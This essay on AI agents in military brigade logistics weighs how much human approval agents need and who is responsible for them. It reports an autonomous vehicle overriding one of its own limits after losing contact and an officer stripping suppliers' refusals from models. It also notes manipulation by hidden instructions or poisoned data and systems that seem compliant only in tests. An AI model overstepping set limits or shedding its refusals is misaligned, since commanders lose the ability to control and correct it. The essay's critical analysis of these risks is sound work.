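NATO's principle of clear human responsibility doesn't settle which nation's personnel are responsible. Under international law, a state that borrows another state's officials can be responsible for what they do while acting on its behalf and under its control. It is uncertain how that rule would apply to software that one nation owns and updates while another acts on its output.

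When a Dutch battalion joins an American brigade, the rules for even a routine fuel transfer change. The brigade's agent is allowed to move up to 5,000 litres between "the brigade's battalions", but moving American fuel to a Dutch battalion is a transaction between two governments. American forces usually make such transfers under agreements that require repayment or replacement, and only authorised people may place or accept the orders. A limit that was lawful before the Dutch arrived could therefore permit an unauthorised transfer afterwards.

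The nations should sign a written agreement on these matters before they connect their agents or give any agent authority to act through the shared system. For each agent, the agreement should name the nation that owns it, the officer who can disconnect it, and the units and stocks it may affect. It should also state whether the agent's output is advice or clearance, and how soon investigators from the other nations can see its log.

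The agreement will slow some convoys because a Dutch officer may have to approve what an American officer has already approved. The nations could reduce the delay by giving one Dutch officer in the brigade headquarters the power to decide for all the Dutch trucks. They could also stage the mine incident in an exercise to find out whether investigators from all three countries can agree on which officer should have stopped the convoy.

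## Should agents act without approval of each decision?

The brigade's authority table requires a person to approve some decisions one at a time. Several writers think that armed forces ask for too many of these approvals. None of them wants an agent without limits. They want a commander to state a purpose and some limits, and then let the agent act inside them as an officer would. Their case comes down to four premises:

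1. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
2. Human review is the slowest step in a decision.
3. A commander's intent can bound an agent as it bounds a human subordinate.
4. For some decisions, delay costs more than error.

The first two premises explain why requiring approval has drawbacks, the third explains why dropping it would be safe, and the fourth identifies the decisions where dropping it makes sense. The argument doesn't strictly need the first premise, because a hospital that is running out of blood needs the convoy quickly even if the enemy makes decisions slowly.

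### Does the faster side gain an advantage?

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) compares decision advantage to a game of chess in which one player makes three moves for every one the other makes. American plans for a whole theatre can take up to two years to complete, and by then the enemy may have weapons the planners never considered, as happened with small attack drones in Ukraine. Tadross and Jonker (2026), two Scale AI executives, add in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that in a war with China the United States might not have even two days.

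Scale AI has a commercial interest in this argument. It holds the prototype contract for Thunderforge, an AI planning system that two American commands are testing, and it wants the Pentagon to turn such prototypes into permanently funded programmes. Chess is also a poor comparison for logistics, because a chess piece arrives at once while a convoy may need two hours. A brigade that changes its orders every half hour will mostly confuse its drivers.

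The company's historical example is the Dowding System, Britain's air defence network in 1940. Women in an underground room combined radar reports into one picture so that headquarters could launch its fighters, which had limited fuel, at the right moment. People made all the decisions, so the example is good evidence for moving information quickly but not for removing human approval.

The Cipher Brief essay, which draws mainly on cyber defence, argues that a force that keeps a person at the "decide" step will be orders of magnitude slower than an adversary that lets its machines decide and act without one. The essay limits this claim to decisions where the difference in speed determines the outcome, which leaves out most planning and logistics.

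Annett and Giordano worry that when both sides automate, systems built for speed can drive each other into cycles of action and reaction that nobody can follow. But slowing your own software to prevent this doesn't slow the enemy's. That objection is strong in cyber defence, where an intruder carries on while the defender waits, but much weaker in supply, because no enemy agent responds to each truck within seconds.

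An enemy can also exploit speed by feeding an agent false information. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* warns that a headquarters with too few human analysts could very efficiently process a corrupted picture of the battlefield. Scale AI itself lists hidden instructions in routine reports, tampered training data and physical decoys among the ways to defeat agents. It acknowledges that a manipulated agent might send important assets to the wrong place or propose bad plans that hurried people approve.

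A brigade usually gains an advantage by deciding before a deadline. If a convoy will reach a turn-off in 20 minutes, an answer in eight minutes is as good as an answer in one second, but it would come too late if the turn-off were six minutes away.

### Is human review the slowest step?

The Cipher Brief and Scale AI both treat the person in the loop as the limit on speed. Scale AI wants commanders to be on the loop instead, supervising agents without approving each decision.

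However, many staffs lose most of their time to work that would remain if approvals were abolished. The Modern War Institute article on Army planning describes "product churn", which begins after the commander has settled on a concept. Each small change to the plan forces the staff to update timelines, task lists and rehearsal materials, and they spend a disproportionate amount of effort keeping these documents consistent.

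Agents can make the second premise true by preparing the requests. In the queue example, waiting and review made up a small part of the delay when people prepared the requests, and nearly all of it when busy agents did. A headquarters should therefore first have agents prepare the requests, and then measure whether approval is what slows it down.

The Cipher Brief also argues that there is little point in using an agent if a reviewer repeats its work, but there may be little point in having the reviewer if she doesn't. The essay's example is Microsoft's "digital escort" programme. Engineers in China maintained American government cloud systems, and US-based escorts formally entered the changes for them, often without understanding what they were entering.

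But a reviewer can add a lot without repeating the work. The brigade operations officer can learn that the artillery needs its fuel by telephoning the artillery, without recalculating the fuel forecast. The essay accepts that reviewers catch some errors that AI systems are bad at recognising. A reviewer who knows less than the agent and has nobody to ask only adds delay, so approval is most useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, or can find it out in the time available.

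### Can a commander's intent bound an agent?

Maj. Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, is the most enthusiastic about commanding agents. As a hobby, he runs dozens of them in his basement, where they look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it. He gives them a purpose and limits, and they keep working when he can't be reached. Nichols wants the Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates under a commander rather than as tools that staff "use". The commander would be responsible for every risk the agents take, so nobody could blame the software. He would start this approach with intelligence and cyber operations and would not extend it to lethal force.

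His evidence that agents can follow intent comes from his own trial and error. He admits that he loses only his own money when they fail and that he is his only auditor. Buying a graphics card is also an easier test than supplying a brigade, because the agent can compare the asking price with other prices and no unit depends on the card.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes that people keep command while machines share in control. In its hypothetical battlefield example, a commander tells a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to a field hospital by a partly covered route. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time.

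The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it starts the detour without approval. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves.

The paper presents this as mission command working properly, but the vehicle decided for itself that one of its limits no longer applied. Few commanders would object to a detour that adds less than three minutes to a 40-minute drive, but the same reasoning could justify a 70% detour. If the 7% detour comes on top of the earlier slowdown, the total delay is 9% or 10%, while the message mentions only the detour. And if losing the link gives the vehicle more freedom, an enemy can cause that by jamming the link.

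The commander could have prevented all this by adding a sentence on what to do if he didn't reply. The example therefore supports having commanders set limits in advance, including a default for when they don't reply. It gives much less support to letting an agent infer from the purpose which limits it may relax.

Annett and Giordano say that the commercial model, in which autonomous agents are "primary drivers", is fundamentally inappropriate for military command and control. They see insubordination in unexpected behaviour that software companies may welcome. They want AI to improve human thinking while people keep judgment and responsibility in important matters.

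In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has supervised uncrewed combat aircraft makes a good case that an agent's action can be both unexpected and correct, so operators who treat every surprise as a malfunction lose much of the agent's value. The pilot wants a manual that rates each task by how hard it is for the agent and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. This approach depends on someone having time to judge each surprise. An officer watching one aircraft may have time, but an officer overseeing forty convoys probably doesn't, so she should allow unexpected actions mainly where she can reverse them later.

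### How far is an agent like a subordinate?

A commander who delegates to an officer relies on their shared training, the officer's record, her willingness to question an order and her accountability for her actions. An agent can have some of these.

An agent and a commander could develop something close to shared training. An article for The Cove, an Australian Army website, imagines "Niner+", an agent that has trained beside one battlegroup commander for years and can tell when fatigue or excitement is affecting his decisions. But this closeness could undermine the rest of the staff. The commander may have known his intelligence officer, a young captain, for only a few weeks, so he will tend to believe the agent when it disagrees with the captain. If he is killed, his successor must either discard what the agent has learned over the years or rely on an agent with far more experience of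 the battlegroup's command than she has. If she defers to it by instinct, the agent will in effect command the battlegroup.

Trust between people is also mutual. Soldiers take risks partly because they trust their commander. *Meaningful Human Command* accepts that a machine can't return trust, but argues that a commander's confidence in what it can do within set bounds may be enough. The paper also warns that people may imagine a bond. If a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, soldiers might think it has grown fond of him, when the cause is a quirk in the scoring that shaped its behaviour.

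An agent's performance can be documented more fully than an officer's because software can log every decision, whereas few commanders know precisely at what hours a lieutenant performs poorly. Scale AI describes a 2020 Pentagon experiment with cameras that automatically detect intruders. The system was at least as accurate as human operators in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The resulting instructions recommended halving the number of guards in good conditions and using the maximum number in poor ones.

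An agent's record on some tasks is hard to extend to new ones. Nichols cites results from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a 30-hour robotics task, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Headquarters staff can assume that an officer who can plan a division's supplies can also add up fuel figures, but they have to test an agent on both. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, adds that a system may appear compliant in tests and behave differently in use.

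Nichols points out that copies of an agent can also fail together. Suppose that ten brigades each have a supply officer with a 1% chance of misreading an unusual order. If their mistakes are independent, there is practically no chance that all ten will misread it. If ten copies of one agent have the same error rate but always read orders the same way, there is a 1% chance that all ten will misread it. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but simultaneous mistakes are worse because a division can rescue one brigade that has run out of fuel but not ten. However, engineers who find the fault in one copy can correct it in all of them.

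Questioning an order is harder to assess. An agent can repeat an order back, as the vehicle with the wounded soldier does, and ask about a gap it recognises. A good officer also objects when an order is clear but wrong. Nichols is inconsistent about this. He argues that respecting the chain of command requires being able to choose whether to follow a rule, and he thinks subordinates can do this but tools cannot. But he also removes the refusals that suppliers build into their models, and suggests that military engineers could do the same, provided officials test the altered model before a unit gets it.

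His reason is that those refusals may protect the supplier from liability or follow a foreign government's rules. Even so, removing an agent's refusals makes it more like a tool. Before relying on an agent to object, a brigade could give it ten flawed orders, such as one to transport shells in ambulances, and count how many it questions.

An agent can't be answerable for its decisions. In Nichols's account, answerability doesn't pass down a chain of agents along with the tasks. A headquarters can retrain or withdraw an agent, but the threat of punishment won't make the agent careful, as it might a lieutenant. People can't pass the blame to an agent either. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* warns commanders that "the algorithm made a choice" will not be a strong legal defence.

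The comparison with mission command is good enough to justify giving an agent narrow tasks, with limits that a runtime gate can check. Full mission command also relies on subordinates to notice when the limits themselves have become wrong. Agents have the least track record in making that judgment, and nobody can hold an agent responsible for guessing badly.

### When does delay cost more than error?

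The fourth premise is the least controversial. It means only that asking for approval sometimes does more harm than a reviewer would prevent, which the escalation rule allows for. The dispute is about which decisions this applies to.

Scale AI suggests that effects that are time-critical, tightly bounded or largely reversible may justify a high degree of autonomy. It expects individual targeting, urban operations and strategic escalation to need a direct human decision, even if that takes longer. The first criterion is dangerous if urgency alone is enough to justify autonomy. An order to send a convoy down an uncleared route may be time-critical, but nobody can reverse it once a truck hits a mine. The Cipher Brief separates reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences. These distinctions are a better guide because none of them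 depends on urgency.

An agent can also create urgency by asking for a decision late. The request about the artillery's fuel reached the operations officer only 25 minutes before the deadline, although the main supply route had closed that afternoon. A rule that lets an agent act alone whenever time is short would give it more freedom when it had planned badly.

Some emergencies leave no time for a human to approve each decision. For these, *Meaningful Human Command* discusses the "advance control directive", proposed by Devitt in 2023 and modelled on the instructions that patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would write down which actions a system may take in which situations, so a human would still decide, but earlier. As with patients' instructions, the weakness is that the real situation may differ from the one the person imagined.

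### Three decisions in the brigade

| Decision | Does speed matter? | Can a gate check the limit? | What could a reviewer add? | Approve each one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder rations and common parts | Rarely | Yes, by quantity | Almost nothing | No |
| Move a convoy under fire to a cleared route | Yes, until the turn-off | Yes, from a list of routes | News of the enemy, if she has it in time | No, but the convoy leader may refuse |
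| Give one unit's fuel to another | Sometimes | Only the quantity | The reason why the fuel is there | Yes |

The case for letting the agent restock by itself is mainly that it saves staff time, not that it helps beat the enemy. Suppose the agent places 60 routine orders a day and an officer spends two minutes checking each one, or two hours in total. If 2% of the orders are wrong and each mistake takes 20 minutes to correct, perfect checking would save only 24 minutes a day.

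Rerouting under fire fits all four premises best. Suppose the turn-off is so close that the reviewer answers in time only one time in three. Staying on the shelled road carries a 10% chance of losing trucks, and the cleared alternative carries 2%. The average risk is then about 7% if the agent waits for approval and 2% if it acts alone.

These figures assume the enemy doesn't adapt. If the agent always switches to the same cleared route when shells land, an enemy can shell the first road and ambush the convoy on the second. A reviewer at headquarters may not know about the ambush either, but the sergeant in the first truck might notice that the village ahead is suspiciously empty. She should be able to refuse the new route without asking anyone.

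The third premise does not hold for taking the artillery's fuel. The commander's intent may establish which battalion matters most, but neither the intent nor a gate that checks quantities can show whether the guns will need the fuel. Approval also takes little time, since a telephone call lasts five minutes and loading the trucks takes half an hour. The commander could speed up approval by ranking the units in advance, but a person should still decide.

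### Disagreements about facts and about values

The writers disagree less about these three decisions than their language suggests. Nichols does not extend the argument to lethal force, and The Cipher Brief sees value in human decisions about logistics. Annett and Giordano reserve human judgment for consequential decisions, which are unlikely to include ordering rations. Their proposal, SYNTHComm, also relies on constraints that commanders set beforehand. The writers disagree mainly about decisions such as the one on the artillery's fuel, where one unit bears a risk so that another can move.

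Evidence could settle part of that argument, including how often agents misread an order, how many errors reviewers catch and how much an enemy gains from a few minutes' delay. Nichols proposes giving about six officers a ten-person agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would include a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology, and would keep records of model versions, orders, agent taskings and human interventions. Those records would show how often people had to step in and how many tasks the agents created themselves. They wouldn't show whether approval of each decision works better, because none of the units would have to use it.

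Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements. Annett and Giordano argue that tracing a recommendation back to its sources doesn't justify it, because somebody still has to judge whether the action should happen at all. They are writing about force, but the same point applies to a fuel decision that leaves gun crews unable to move after they fire. Nichols thinks it is enough that a commander chose to field the agent and answers for the result. If tests showed that the agent allocated scarce fuel as well as the army's best supply officer, Nichols would have good reason to let it decide, but Annett and Giordano could still object that nobody had made a moral judgment about those crews. Project Ploughshares takes a view similar to Annett and Giordano's, and wants the human role to be a core design principle instead of a leftover constraint.

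The other dispute about values is how to weigh harm from waiting against harm from acting. Suppose agents that reroute convoys without approval lose one convoy in a hundred, and waiting for approval loses two because some convoys sit under fire. Anyone who counts only the losses will let the agents act. Someone who thinks a person should make every choice that risks lives might accept losing two in a hundred, though probably not ten. The soldiers in the trucks have the most at stake, and a commander who sets the rule should be able to explain it to them.
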